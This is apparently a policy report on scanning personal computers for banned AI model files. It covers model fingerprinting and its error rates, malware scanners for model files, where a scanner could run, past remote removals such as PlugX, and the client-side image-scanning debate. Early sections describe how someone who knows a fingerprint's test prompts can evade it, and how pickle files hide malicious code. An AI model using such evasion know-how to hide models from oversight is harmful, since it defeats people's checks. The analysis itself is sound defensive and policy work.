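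Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, built 300 prompts for each model they wanted to recognise. Each prompt tests which of two words the model is more likely to begin its answer with. They tuned the prompts so that the original model only slightly prefers one word, because an unrelated model will then often prefer the other. A suspect model's score is the share of the 300 prompts on which it prefers the same word as the original. They set the threshold for a match at the average score of unrelated models plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how widely those scores vary.

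The test covered five original models, 463 fine-tuned versions and 230 quantised ones in the GGUF format. With access to the model's probabilities for each word, the scanner caught between 90% and 97% of the fine-tuned versions and between 87% and 96% of the quantised ones, depending on the original. With access only to the words, it caught between 81% and 98%. It wrongly matched at most 1.5% of unrelated models and usually none. The fine-tuned models it missed had mostly become much worse at general tasks, so missing them might not matter much to a scheme.

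Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, had much less success with text alone. They gave models programming tasks, then swapped a few letters in the instructions and measured how the answers changed. A model and its descendants should react similarly. With 13 originals and 149 other models from LeaFBench, their method caught 40% of descendants while wrongly matching 1% of unrelated models, and the older methods of the same kind that they tested did worse. Hu and colleagues may have had better results partly because they collected more answers. They asked each of their 300 prompts 100 times, whereas Han and colleagues collected 200 answers from each model. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) also points out that answers are unreliable evidence, because a model picks its words partly at random.

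A scanner on somebody's computer could usually open the model file, so it would not need to rely on text alone. It would still have to load and run the model, perhaps while the owner was using the computer for something else.

### How scanners for hidden code perform

Hugging Face already scans the models that people upload, but it searches for harmful code and leaked passwords, so a banned model that contained neither would pass. Criminals can hide malicious code in models saved in pickle, an older file format, because a pickle file can contain instructions that a computer carries out when it opens the file. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), Hugging Face runs an antivirus program, its own check of pickle files and scanning services from two security companies.

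Scanners that look for malicious code in model files can be fooled. Ali and Case checked 145,000 models from three public sites by running each one and watching what it did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Four existing scanners, which look for suspicious instructions without running the model, caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of them. One of the malicious models gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. It stayed on the site undetected for three days, during which people downloaded it 108 times. Ali and Case also tried 29 published ways of disguising malicious code, and none of the existing scanners caught them all.

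These scanners also flag harmless models. *Pickleball* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that finds names in English text and has over a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner marked parts of its file as suspicious, and the researchers had to read the code of the model and its supporting software to confirm it was safe. In a test, their own tool blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused to load about a fifth of 252 harmless ones. A user can override a mistaken warning, but a scheme that deletes files would have to restore any it deleted by mistake.

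### What a small error rate means

Suppose that a billion computers each hold 50 large permitted files, and a scanner checks them all. If it wrongly flags one permitted file in a million, it makes 50,000 false flags. If a million of the computers also hold one banned model each and the scanner catches 90% of these, it correctly flags 900,000 files, so about one flag in 19 is wrong. If it instead wrongly flags 1% of permitted files, it makes 500 million false flags, and fewer than one flag in 500 is right.

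Checking headers first would greatly reduce these numbers. If that left one model file for every ten computers, the scan would have to fingerprint 100 million files, and an error rate of one in a million would produce only about 100 false matches. No published fingerprint study has come close to demonstrating that rate. Tang and colleagues found no false matches for TrFP in 672 unrelated pairs, which is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one in 220. At that rate, the scan would wrongly flag about 450,000 files. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take around three million unrelated pairs without an error.

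All these figures are for a blocklist with a single entry. Each additional entry gives every file another chance of matching by mistake. A single error could also affect many computers, because many people have the same files. If a fingerprint wrongly matched Gemini Nano, the model that Chrome installs by itself, the scanner would flag it on every computer that had that version. The operators would probably notice and correct the error quickly, but perhaps not before the software had deleted many copies.

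Exact hashes avoid accidental matches, so errors would come from the people who compile the list. If an official entered the hash of a lawful model by mistake, the scanner would remove that model wherever it found it.

### How long a scan takes

Hashing a file means reading all of it, so the time it takes depends mainly on the speed of the disk. The estimates below assume typical read speeds and, for the fastest drives, a processor that can hash about 2 GB a second. The larger file is the size of Kimi K3's 4-bit weights.

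| Storage | Speed | 4 GB file | 1.4 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | 150 MB a second | 27 seconds | 2 hours 36 minutes |
| Older solid-state drive | 500 MB a second | 8 seconds | 47 minutes |
| Fast solid-state drive | 2,000 MB a second | 2 seconds | 12 minutes |

Reading fifty 4 GB files from a hard disk would take about 22 minutes. A scanner could avoid most of that work by comparing file sizes first, since a file that differs in size from a banned model cannot be an exact copy of it. It could also save its results and rescan only files that had changed.

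Checking a model's fingerprint takes more computing. Hu and colleagues needed 14 seconds to check a model with 8 billion weights when they could see its output probabilities, and about 28 minutes when they could see only the text it produced. They used a professional graphics card with 24 GB of memory, so an ordinary laptop would take much longer. A computer that had stored Kimi K3 but lacked the memory to run it could not run this kind of test.

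### Encryption and deliberate disguise

An encrypted file looks like random data, so neither a hash nor a fingerprint can identify the model inside. Software can sometimes tell that a file is encrypted. Sun and colleagues measured how random each file was on a scale from 0 to 8. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and the researchers treated anything above 7.99 as encrypted after ruling out compressed files. But backups and password stores are encrypted too, so treating every encrypted file as suspect would affect far more people than those with banned models.

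A program has to decrypt an encrypted model in the computer's memory before running it. Sun and colleagues used simple techniques to recover models from memory in 66% of the apps that tried to protect them. A scanner could do the same if the model was running at the time and the scanner had permission to read other programs' memory.

Someone might also alter a model to escape a fingerprint. Tang and colleagues simulated a person who knew exactly how TrFP worked but not which 200 texts it used. This person could not bring the similarity below the threshold, and harder attempts damaged the model. On texts the person did know, the similarity fell almost to its minimum of −1. Hu and colleagues likewise found that someone with their exact prompts could escape detection entirely, while someone who knew only the general method almost always failed.

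Keeping a fingerprint's test texts secret makes it robust, but software on a billion personal computers cannot keep them secret for long, because anyone can examine a copy. The operator could keep the tests on a server, but then the scanner would have to upload the model file, or a large part of it, instead of checking it on the owner's computer.

### Banning a capability

A law could ban models by what they can do, such as give useful help with a biological weapon, rather than by name. That would cover new models and altered copies. But a scanner would have no code to look for, so it would have to run each model, question it and judge the answers.

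The result would depend on how the scanner tested the model. A model may refuse a blunt question but answer a rephrased one, and it may do better with a search engine or a little fine-tuning, so failing the test does not prove that it lacks the ability. Judging the answers takes expertise, since a plausible recipe may not work. The test would also generate dangerous material on people's own computers. Somebody would have to decide how much help is too much, when much of the same chemistry or biology is in textbooks.

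Size is easier to check, and a law could ban every open model above a certain number of weights. But size is a crude guide to danger, and the ban would not cover a small model trained for one harmful purpose.

Specialists would probably test models in a laboratory and add the dangerous ones to a blocklist, so that the scanner only had to find matches. Each altered copy would need to be judged again, because fine-tuning can add a dangerous ability to a harmless model or remove one from a banned model. A fingerprint that survives fine-tuning would give the same result before and after the change.

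## Who would run the scanner, and how would it delete a file?

A government that wanted to scan for banned models and delete them would probably order Microsoft, Apple and the antivirus companies to add the models to the lists of malicious software they already send out. Their programs can already read nearly every file on a disk and delete some. But owners of home computers can usually turn their antivirus off, and Linux users can choose a system with no scanner. A scanner that owners could not remove would need deeper control of the machine, so an error or a hack would do more damage.

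### Where the scanner could sit

| Place | What it could check | How an owner could avoid it | On Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that runs models | Models opened in that program | Use another program | Anyone can build a copy without the check |
| Antivirus software | Nearly all files | Switch it off or exclude a folder | Few home users install any |
| Operating system | Nearly all files and running programs | Change to another system | Users can pick or build a version without it |
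| Graphics driver | Weights as they load onto the card | Keep an old driver, or run the model on the main processor | Works only with the card maker's own driver |
| Firmware | Unencrypted disks, before the system starts | Replace the firmware, which is hard | Works if it can read Linux disk formats |

A check inside the program that runs models would intrude least, because it would examine only models the owner tried to load. It would also be the easiest to avoid. The security-monitoring company Splunk explains in *From Discovery to Defense* that Ollama and LM Studio are in effect easier ways to use llama.cpp, which also runs on its own. The code of llama.cpp is public, so anyone could remove the check and share the modified version.

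Antivirus software examines files as they arrive and as programs open them. Microsoft says an administrator of a Windows PC, who at home is usually the owner, can exclude a file or folder from these checks or turn them off temporarily. Installing another company's compatible antivirus turns off Microsoft's own, Defender.

Some employers already use such software to look for local models on staff computers. Splunk's *LLM Model File Creation* describes a search that flags new files with names ending in .gguf or .safetensors on Windows machines. It reports the files but does not delete them. The search is off by default, and Splunk warns that it will also flag developers and researchers doing approved work. Microsoft says a preview feature of Defender lists the AI tools on a company's Windows machines, including Ollama's desktop app, for the company's security team. VentureBeat's *Your developers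 are already running AI locally* advises companies to scan for GGUF files larger than 2 GB. None of these tools looks for a particular banned model, and they work only on machines the employer manages. The security company Zentera points out that no such product can see software on a machine where the product isn't installed.

Apple builds its antivirus, XProtect, into macOS. XProtect checks an app when a user first opens it, when the app changes, and when Apple updates the patterns that identify malware, according to Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS*. It scans only apps, so Apple would have to extend it to model files, which are data and often much larger. No single company controls Linux. Many groups publish their own versions, and users may change the code. A law could oblige the larger publishers to include a scanner, but a user could delete it or download a version without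 one from abroad.

The forum proposal for certified models would put its check in the graphics driver, the software through which other programs use a graphics card. Nvidia tried a similar restriction in February 2021, when it halved the speed at which its new RTX 3060 card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping that miners would leave more cards for gamers. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, described the limit as essentially a form of DRM. It relied on the hardware, firmware and driver together, yet within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed it, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Recognising a model might be harder than recognising Ethereum mining, because the driver receives blocks of numbers, sometimes already converted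 to another format, rather than the original file.

Firmware, the software stored on a computer's own chips, starts the machine before the operating system loads. A scanner there would be the hardest for an owner to remove. But it usually could not read an encrypted disk, and every manufacturer would have to write a scanner and keep its list of banned models up to date. Defender's offline scan gets some of the same benefit without changing the firmware. It restarts the computer and checks the disk before Windows loads, which makes it harder for malware to hide.

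A computer kept offline would escape new bans wherever the scanner ran, because the scanner would keep using the last list it had received. A computer that had been offline since before the scheme began would have no scanner. Owners could still copy new models onto either computer from a USB stick.

### One file, from blocklist to deletion

Suppose a regulator bans a modified chatbot with 8 billion weights, and somebody has had a 4 GB copy on a laptop for months. The regulator first adds a blocklist entry with a hash or fingerprint and an instruction for what to do on a match. Apple already uses both narrow entries for malware, which block a known file by its hash, and broader XProtect patterns, which catch variants that Apple has not seen.

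Existing update systems could deliver a new entry on the list to most connected computers within a day or so. A Mac checks for new XProtect patterns once a day by default and for newly blocked hashes much more often. Windows Update delivers malware definitions and, usually once a month, a tool that finds and removes particular widespread threats, according to Microsoft.

The scanner next compares the entry with the files on the disk, including those that have been there for months. It can find a hash match almost at once if it saved the results of earlier scans, but a fingerprint match takes longer.

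What the owner loses then depends on the response:

- **Blocking** stops the model from loading. The owner still has the file and can copy it to another machine. If the regulator listed it by mistake, the model works again as soon as somebody corrects the list.
- **Quarantine** locks the file away, so the owner can no longer copy it, study it or continue training it. It is still on the disk, and the software can put it back.
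- **Deletion** destroys that copy. Someone who had downloaded a wrongly listed model could download it again, but someone who had spent weeks fine-tuning one would lose the work unless they had a backup.
- **Reporting** takes no file but tells somebody else who had it, which nobody can undo. If Britain's possession offence comes into force, a report there could lead to a prosecution.

A scheme could combine a report with any of the other responses, and an owner might well prefer a silent deletion to a block that also alerted the police.

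An appeal would fit best between quarantine and deletion. The software could tell the owner which entry the file had matched and keep it locked for, say, 30 days while the owner asked for a review. With Defender, owners can correct a mistake more quickly by adding the file to a list of allowed threats, which Defender then leaves alone. A compulsory ban could not let owners overrule the scanner, so somebody else would have to decide. With a fingerprint match, the reviewer might need the whole model, and a model that the owner had fine-tuned on private letters or medical notes could reveal their contents.

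Backups would protect owners against mistaken deletions, but they would also preserve banned models. If the scanner ignored backup drives and cloud storage, an owner could restore a deleted model onto an offline machine. If it searched them too, a wrong entry in the list of banned models could destroy every copy of somebody's work.

### Earlier removals from other people's computers

In August 2013 the number of people using Tor, software that hides its users' identities online, appeared to jump from about 1 million to 5.5 million. The cause was Sefnit, a malicious program that had infected more than 4 million Windows computers and used Tor to receive instructions. Microsoft's security products began removing Sefnit, but the copy of Tor it had installed kept running. That version did not update itself, so attackers could exploit any flaw discovered later, according to Help Net Security's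 *Sefnit Trojan endangers users even after removal*.

Microsoft therefore targeted this copy of Tor too. Its security team asked Tor's developers whether an ordinary user might install the program in the folder that Sefnit used. The developers replied that this was "very, very unlikely", O'Neill reported in *Microsoft's secret battle against the Tor botnet*. Microsoft updated its definitions on 27 October 2013 and its monthly removal tool on 12 November, according to a company blog post that a reader quoted on Slashdot (2014).

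Microsoft removed the background service that started Tor automatically on these computers, but left Tor's own files in place. Early reports said that it had deleted Tor itself, and O'Neill's article and CoinDesk's *Microsoft Destroys Bitcoin Mining Botnet Sefnit* (2014) both carry corrections. O'Neill credits the operation with reducing Tor's user numbers by 2 million. Jacob Appelbaum, a Tor developer, told a conference that this was "a lot of power" for Microsoft to have. Tor's executive director, Andrew Lewman, was less worried, because he assumed that Microsoft had acted through antivirus software that users had chosen to install. His argument is weaker for the monthly removal tool, which arrives with ordinary Windows updates.

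The FBI has gone further and deleted files itself. In early 2021 hackers broke into e-mail servers running Microsoft Exchange and left web shells, small scripts that let them return and control the machine. Many owners removed the scripts, but hundreds of servers still had them at the end of March. With a court's permission, the FBI used each web shell to send the server a command to delete that shell, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*. The FBI identified each script by its exact location on the disk and copied it before deleting it. It did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for anything else they had left. The owners had not agreed to the deletion or known about it beforehand, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange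 servers*. The FBI tried to notify them afterwards by e-mail.

The Justice Department announced the second operation in January 2025. It removed PlugX, malware that hackers working for the Chinese government had used to steal information. French police had taken over the server that controlled PlugX, and the malware contained a command to delete itself, as Courthouse News reported. The FBI tested the command and found that it did not collect a computer's contents or affect its legitimate functions. The FBI then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and had removed the malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks when the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. It then notified the owners through their internet providers. Operations in ten countries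 using the French technique sent 59,475 clean-up commands to 5,539 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*.

The owners in all these cases had not chosen the files and usually did not know about them, so removal served their interests. Amazon's deletion of books from Kindle e-readers in 2009 caused much more anger, because customers had paid for them. Most people with a restricted model would be like the Kindle customers, since they would have downloaded the file on purpose. The closest match to Sefnit or PlugX would be a banned model that another program had installed without asking.

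The removals were also narrow. The FBI sent a command to software that it already knew was on the machine, and did not search through anyone's files. Each American operation had a judge's approval for one named target, and the PlugX warrants expired. A blocklist would instead give standing permission to check every computer for a growing number of files. The FBI's method would not work on models, because a model file cannot accept commands as a web shell or PlugX can. A government would need its own software, or a company's, on the machine beforehand.

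The FBI can also limit damage by choosing a reversible step. When it cleaned routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over, it deleted the malicious files but blocked remote access only until owners could secure the devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption*. The comparable step in a scan-and-delete scheme would be to block a model from loading.

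### The removal channel as a target

Any system that can delete files on millions of computers can also do so by mistake or on an intruder's orders. The largest accident so far involved CrowdStrike, a security company that many businesses pay to protect their computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent Windows computers a faulty update that made them crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then it had affected 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). Withdrawing it did not fix computers that had already crashed, and staff generally had to repair them one at a time, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. About 99% of the affected product's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, according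 to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident*.

The faulty file was a list of behaviour for the software to watch for, not program code, much as a blocklist would be a list of models. CrowdStrike released new code in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but it did neither for its lists, which had to keep up with new attacks. The automatic check that should have caught the error had a bug, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). CrowdStrike has since promised to send lists out gradually and give customers more control over when they arrive. A scan-and-delete scheme could also send its lists out gradually, with some delay, but it could hardly let owners decide whether to accept a ban.

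A compulsory scanner on every Windows computer would reach over a hundred times as many machines as the 2024 CrowdStrike update crashed. Its mistakes might also be harder to repair, because a wrong blocklist entry could delete files that had no other copy, whereas the crashes left most people's files intact.

Attackers have also exploited security software. On 20 January 2026 intruders got into an update server of eScan, an Indian antivirus product, and for about two hours it sent customers malware. The malware blocked further updates, so eScan could not repair the infected machines automatically, according to SecurityWeek's *eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack*. The maker says only a small subset of customers were affected. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) found attempted infections on hundreds of machines, and notes that attacks through antivirus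 updates are very rare. In May 2026 attackers were exploiting a flaw in how Defender followed links from one file to another. Attackers who already had some access to a computer could use the flaw to take full control of it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)*.

Supporters of scanning can reply that Microsoft and Apple already have the power to remove software from customers' machines with an update, and that most people accept this because it protects them. They can also argue that adding a few hundred hashes to a malware list would give attackers no new way in. This reply is largely right for a scheme that used existing antivirus software and let owners switch it off, and the added security risk of such a scheme would be small.

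The reply is weaker if owners could not refuse the scanner. Antivirus software protects owners from intruders, so Defender stops other programs from changing its settings but still lets an administrator change them. A compulsory scanner would have to lock out the administrator too. Companies would also be unable to inspect a program with access to all their data. TechRadar's *The UK's on-device scanning plan is a threat to enterprise environments*, an opinion piece by a security author, makes this argument about British plans for devices to detect explicit images, not model files.

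In response to the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft is helping security companies move their products out of the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a trial version that lets antivirus products run as ordinary apps do. A model scanner that ran this way would do less damage if it failed, but the computer's owner could stop it more easily. Making it hard to stop would probably require the kind of deep access that Microsoft wants security products to give up.

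## What does the dispute over scanning phones for illegal images show about privacy?

The longest public argument about software that inspects private files concerns photographs. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check their owners' pictures for known images of child sexual abuse. Specialists call this client-side scanning because the check happens on a person's own device rather than on a company's server. Apple never launched the system, but governments, courts and computer scientists are still arguing about the idea. Their arguments concern photos and messages, so they apply to model files only by analogy.

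### How Apple's system would have worked

Companies had already searched for such pictures on their own servers for years. Child-protection bodies such as America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation can lawfully keep illegal images, and they give companies lists of perceptual hashes to search for. Apple planned to move the comparison onto the phone, in five steps:

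1. Software called NeuralHash reduced each picture to a code of 96 bits. Resizing or recompressing a picture would normally leave its code unchanged.
2. Apple encrypted the codes of known abuse images with a key that only it held, and stored the encrypted list on every iPhone. Owners could not read the list or find out whether one of their pictures was on it.
3. When a phone was about to upload a picture to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage, it computed the code and used the matching position in the encrypted list to lock a small packet of data, which included a low-resolution copy of the picture. Apple could remove the outer lock only if the picture's code was on the list.
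4. A second lock protected the contents. Its key was split into shares, and each matching picture gave Apple one share. Apple needed about 30 to open anything.
5. Apple's staff would then look at the low-resolution copies. If they confirmed the match, Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center.

The fourth step uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and 30 determine a curve whose equation contains powers as high as 29. The phone hid the key in such a curve and put one point in each packet. Only one curve fits 30 points, so they reveal the key, but with 29 points every possible key is still equally likely.

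Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. That figure is so low mostly because an account needed about 30 matches to be flagged. If NeuralHash wrongly matched one innocent picture in a million, somebody who uploaded 100,000 pictures would have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one false match, but the chance of 30 would be far smaller than one in a trillion. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a burst of nearly identical photos could all be wrongly matched together. It also does not cover somebody who creates false matches on purpose.

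### Collisions, delay and withdrawal

That second problem appeared within two weeks. Researchers extracted a version of NeuralHash from software already on Apple's devices, and others soon produced a collision, two unrelated pictures with the same code. Some then built harmless-looking pictures to match a chosen code. An attacker who had the code of an abuse image could send such pictures to a victim, and if the victim saved enough of them to iCloud, Apple's system would raise an alarm. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, and that a second, secret hash on its servers would check matches before staff saw them.

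Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and abandoned the plan in December 2022. According to The Straits Times' *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud*, Apple said in court filings that it had chosen other methods to avoid risks to users' security and privacy. In a 2023 letter to a campaign group, it wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new openings, and that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance of other kinds. Its critics had made similar arguments in 2021. Apple had also begun to offer end-to-end encryption for most iCloud data, including photos, so Apple cannot read that data for customers who turn the encryption on.

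### The case against scanning everyone

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) set out those critics' case most fully, two months after Apple's announcement. Its 14 authors are specialists in security and cryptography, among them Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped invent the kind of encryption that protects web traffic. Their main objection would stand even if Apple's claimed error rate were correct. Police who want to tap a phone normally need a reason to suspect its owner, and often a warrant. Client-side scanning examines everybody's files without either, so the paper regards it as bulk interception carried out on the targets' own devices.

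They also distinguish between shared and private space. A customer who uploads a picture to a company's server has accepted the company's terms, which may include scanning. The owner of a file that stays on a phone or laptop has made no such agreement. Apple's design checked only pictures being uploaded to iCloud, and an owner could avoid the check by switching off iCloud Photos. Abelson and colleagues thought this limit was fragile, because a small change to the software would let it search files that the owner never meant to upload.

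They then applied principles that a Carnegie Endowment study group had proposed in 2019 for police access to phones. One is that a court should authorise each use, and another is that a tool for opening one phone should not be convertible into a tool for opening them all. A scanner fails the second principle even if it stays inactive until a judge approves a search, because it is already installed on every device.

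*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net, reports that in November 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation defended the matching of known images as an effective method that companies already use and that preserves privacy. Under Apple's design, nobody would have learned anything about a person whose pictures did not match. The central disagreement is whether that person has still lost any privacy. If privacy is lost only when somebody else finds something out, nearly all owners would have lost almost none. Abelson and colleagues argue that the loss comes earlier, as soon as there is a search that the owner cannot inspect or refuse and that somebody else can redirect. Apple's encryption protected owners well against curious staff at Apple, but it did not let owners check what the list of known images contained, so the design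 never answered that part of the objection.

The technical objections mostly follow from that secrecy and from putting the scanner in the hands of its targets:

- An attacker could alter an abuse image until its code matched that of, say, a photograph of a protest. A child-protection body might then add the code to the list in good faith, and phones would report people who had the protest picture.
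- Codes can leak what they stand for. A researcher showed that those made by PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used system, can be turned back into grey thumbnails of 26 by 26 pixels, sometimes clear enough to identify a face. Apple's shorter codes seemed much less vulnerable.
- Anyone can study software on their own phone and keep adjusting a picture until the scanner misses it.
- People already harass journalists by sending them abuse images and then reporting them to the police. Automatic reports would make that easier.

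The paper acknowledges that attackers can also frame people when scanning happens on servers. It argues that scanning on the device makes this easier, because attackers can experiment in private and have more places to interfere.

### Where the dispute stood in early December 2026

Britain has come closest to requiring checks on the device itself. On 8 June, then prime minister Keir Starmer gave Apple and Google three months to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude pictures on phones and tablets. The demand covered new and existing devices, and ministers threatened fines and possibly criminal liability for executives, according to the Home Office's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*. Apple already had a feature that detects nudity in some apps on children's devices, but it did not cover the camera or most other companies' apps.

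Ministers judged the companies' changes insufficient, and on 9 September the government, by then led by Andy Burnham, said it would legislate. The filter would have to work across the whole device and be on by default, and only an adult who had passed an age check could turn it off, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids’ devices* (2026) reported that the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, gave no timetable and had not settled which devices the law would cover. The privacy group Big Brother Watch called the aim noble but objected to digital identity checks and surveillance software.

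This plan differs from Apple's because a nudity filter looks for a type of picture, including pictures nobody has seen before, and therefore needs a machine-learning model instead of a list of hashes. The filter also blocks the picture on the spot, and the government's published principles do not mention reports to the police. The Guardian nevertheless described the plan as implying client-side scanning, according to Biometric Update's *Device-level child safety controls to be legislated in UK as deadline expires*.

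The British regulator Ofcom declined to require scanning on devices under the Online Safety Act. It said on 16 November that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices", according to Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. A minister laid Ofcom's new rules for online services before Parliament the same day. In them, Ofcom asks certain services to match uploads against known abuse images and to look for new ones, according to Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*. Large platforms need only search for new images in what users share publicly. Another section of the Act, however, lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited software to find abuse images, even in private messages. The accuracy standards for such software came into force only in September, and Ofcom has not announced that any product meets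 them.

In the United States, Apple's decision to drop its plan led to a lawsuit. Two women, using the names Amy and Jessica, sued on behalf of 2,680 people. They said that images of their abuse as children were still circulating through iCloud and that Apple had chosen not to use available technology to find them. They put the damages at up to $32.8 billion. On 13 July 2026 Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what users post. The plaintiffs cannot refile, though their lawyers were considering an appeal. West Virginia's attorney general had brought a similar case in February, which was continuing at the time, according to Maruf and Duffy (2026), *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*.

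Wise wrote that the law allows Apple to scan its storage but doesn't require it to. Lawmakers could require it, she added, but millions of people would lose some privacy. She did not treat that loss as decisive, and called the abused children "the collateral damage of our ineffective legal landscape". The law professor Eric Goldman replied in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) that she had passed too quickly over encryption, which protects people from criminals as well as from governments. He also thought that Apple had brought some of the pressure on itself, because designing a scanner and then abandoning it had shown governments and plaintiffs that the company was willing to build one. A company that wrote a scanner for model files could expect similar pressure.

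In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation, which opponents call Chat Control, that would let an authority order messaging services to search for child abuse images and for adults grooming children. The orders could have covered end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the search would have had to happen on users' devices. The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its position in November 2023. In October 2025 Denmark, which was chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed dropping compulsory orders, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*.

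The temporary law that permitted voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages lapsed in April 2026, after the Parliament refused by 307 votes to 306 to extend it. A replacement adopted in July lasts until April 2028 and excludes encrypted messages. Negotiators on the permanent law had provisionally agreed on the same exclusion. But a document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, now chairing the member states, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, according to the news site netzpolitik.org's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. More than 600 scientists from 34 countries signed a letter against it. The next round of talks was due on 8 December, and the Parliament was still asking for searches aimed at individual suspects.

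Five years after Apple's announcement, no legislature in Britain, the United States or the EU had required phones to search their owners' files for illegal images, even though the case for doing so was unusually strong. The images are illegal almost everywhere, and each copy harms a real victim. The case for scanning computers for AI models would be weaker, because people disagree about which models are dangerous and a copy on a disk may hurt nobody.

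### What carries over to model files

Much of the European dispute is about the secrecy of messages. This concern largely does not apply to a scan-and-delete scheme for AI models, because a model stored on a disk is not a message and the scheme need not read conversations or interfere with encrypted chat.

The objection about stored files is stronger against scanning for AI models. Apple would have checked only pictures that an owner had chosen to upload to its servers, and owners could have avoided the checks by switching off iCloud Photos. A model scanner would have to check files that are never uploaded, and a compulsory one could not let owners opt out.

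Exact matching with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 would solve several of the technical problems. There is no known way to build a second file with the same hash as a given file, so nobody could send a harmless file that passes for a banned model, or secretly add a photograph to the list by giving it the same hash as a model. An attacker could still plant the real model on someone's computer, although a file of several gigabytes is harder to add unnoticed than a picture.

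The list could also be public. Hashes of 10,000 banned files would take up only 320 KB, so every computer could download the whole list and check its own files against it, without Apple's elaborate encryption. People with a lawful model could look up its hash and confirm that it wasn't banned. But a hash that nobody recognises might belong to a leaked document instead of a model, and only someone who had that document could tell. Publishing the hashes might also help people find the banned files, since some download sites display the same hashes.

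These advantages apply only to exact copies. To catch altered versions, a scanner would need fingerprints, and the risk of false or forged matches would return. Apple's main protection against such matches, waiting for 30 before acting, would not work. Apple could wait because it was looking for people with collections of pictures. A person with a banned model might have only one, so the scanner would have to act on the first match. Human review would also be harder. A reviewer can recognise an abuse image at a glance, but would have to run tests on a model to find out what it was.

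A scanner's design determines how much of the disk it reads. If it ruled out most files by their headers alone, it would reveal almost nothing about letters or family photos. But it would need permission to open every file, and a later update could make it read further. Critics fear this kind of expansion most. Abelson and colleagues recommend limits on which formats a scanner can examine, which parts of a device it can reach and who chooses its targets. They cite office scanners and copiers that block the copying of banknotes as machines built for one narrow check. A model scanner could be similarly narrow if the operating system let it open only model files and denied it an internet connection. This limit would protect users much better if one company ran the scanner and another enforced the limit.

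Some files need more protection than others. TechRadar's opinion piece complains that the British plan for phones has no clear exemptions for legal, medical and financial records. A scanner that checked only file formats would barely affect such records, but one that uploaded suspicious files for review might expose them.

### What a match reveals about an owner

While a match with a known abuse image is strong evidence of a crime, a match with a model usually reveals less about what its owner has done, because a novelist, a security tester and a fraudster can all use the same chatbot. The file does not record the owner's conversations, so a match would show that a person had the model but not what they had asked it.

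Merely having a particular model can still reveal private facts about its owner. A model with its refusals removed and extra training in hacking suggests that the owner works in computer security or wants to break into something. If a government banned chatbots trained on the writings of an opposition movement, a match would suggest the owner's politics. Many people run models without safeguards because commercial chatbots refuse to write sexual material, and a fine-tuned model's name or description may state which tastes it caters to. These owners often choose a local model so that no company will know. A fine-tuned model may also reproduce pieces of the private letters or notes somebody trained it on.

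A scheme would expose far less if it compared files on the owner's computer than if it sent a list of models to a server, because the list would show the operator every lawful model as well as the banned ones.

Scanning may also reveal private matters to someone at home. Abelson and colleagues warn that a nudity detector could reveal a gay teenager's pictures to parents before the teenager has come out, or alert a violent man that his partner is sending pictures to someone else. A pop-up on a shared computer about the removal of a named sex chatbot could do similar damage, even if the police were never involved.

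### Antivirus software and scanners that report nothing

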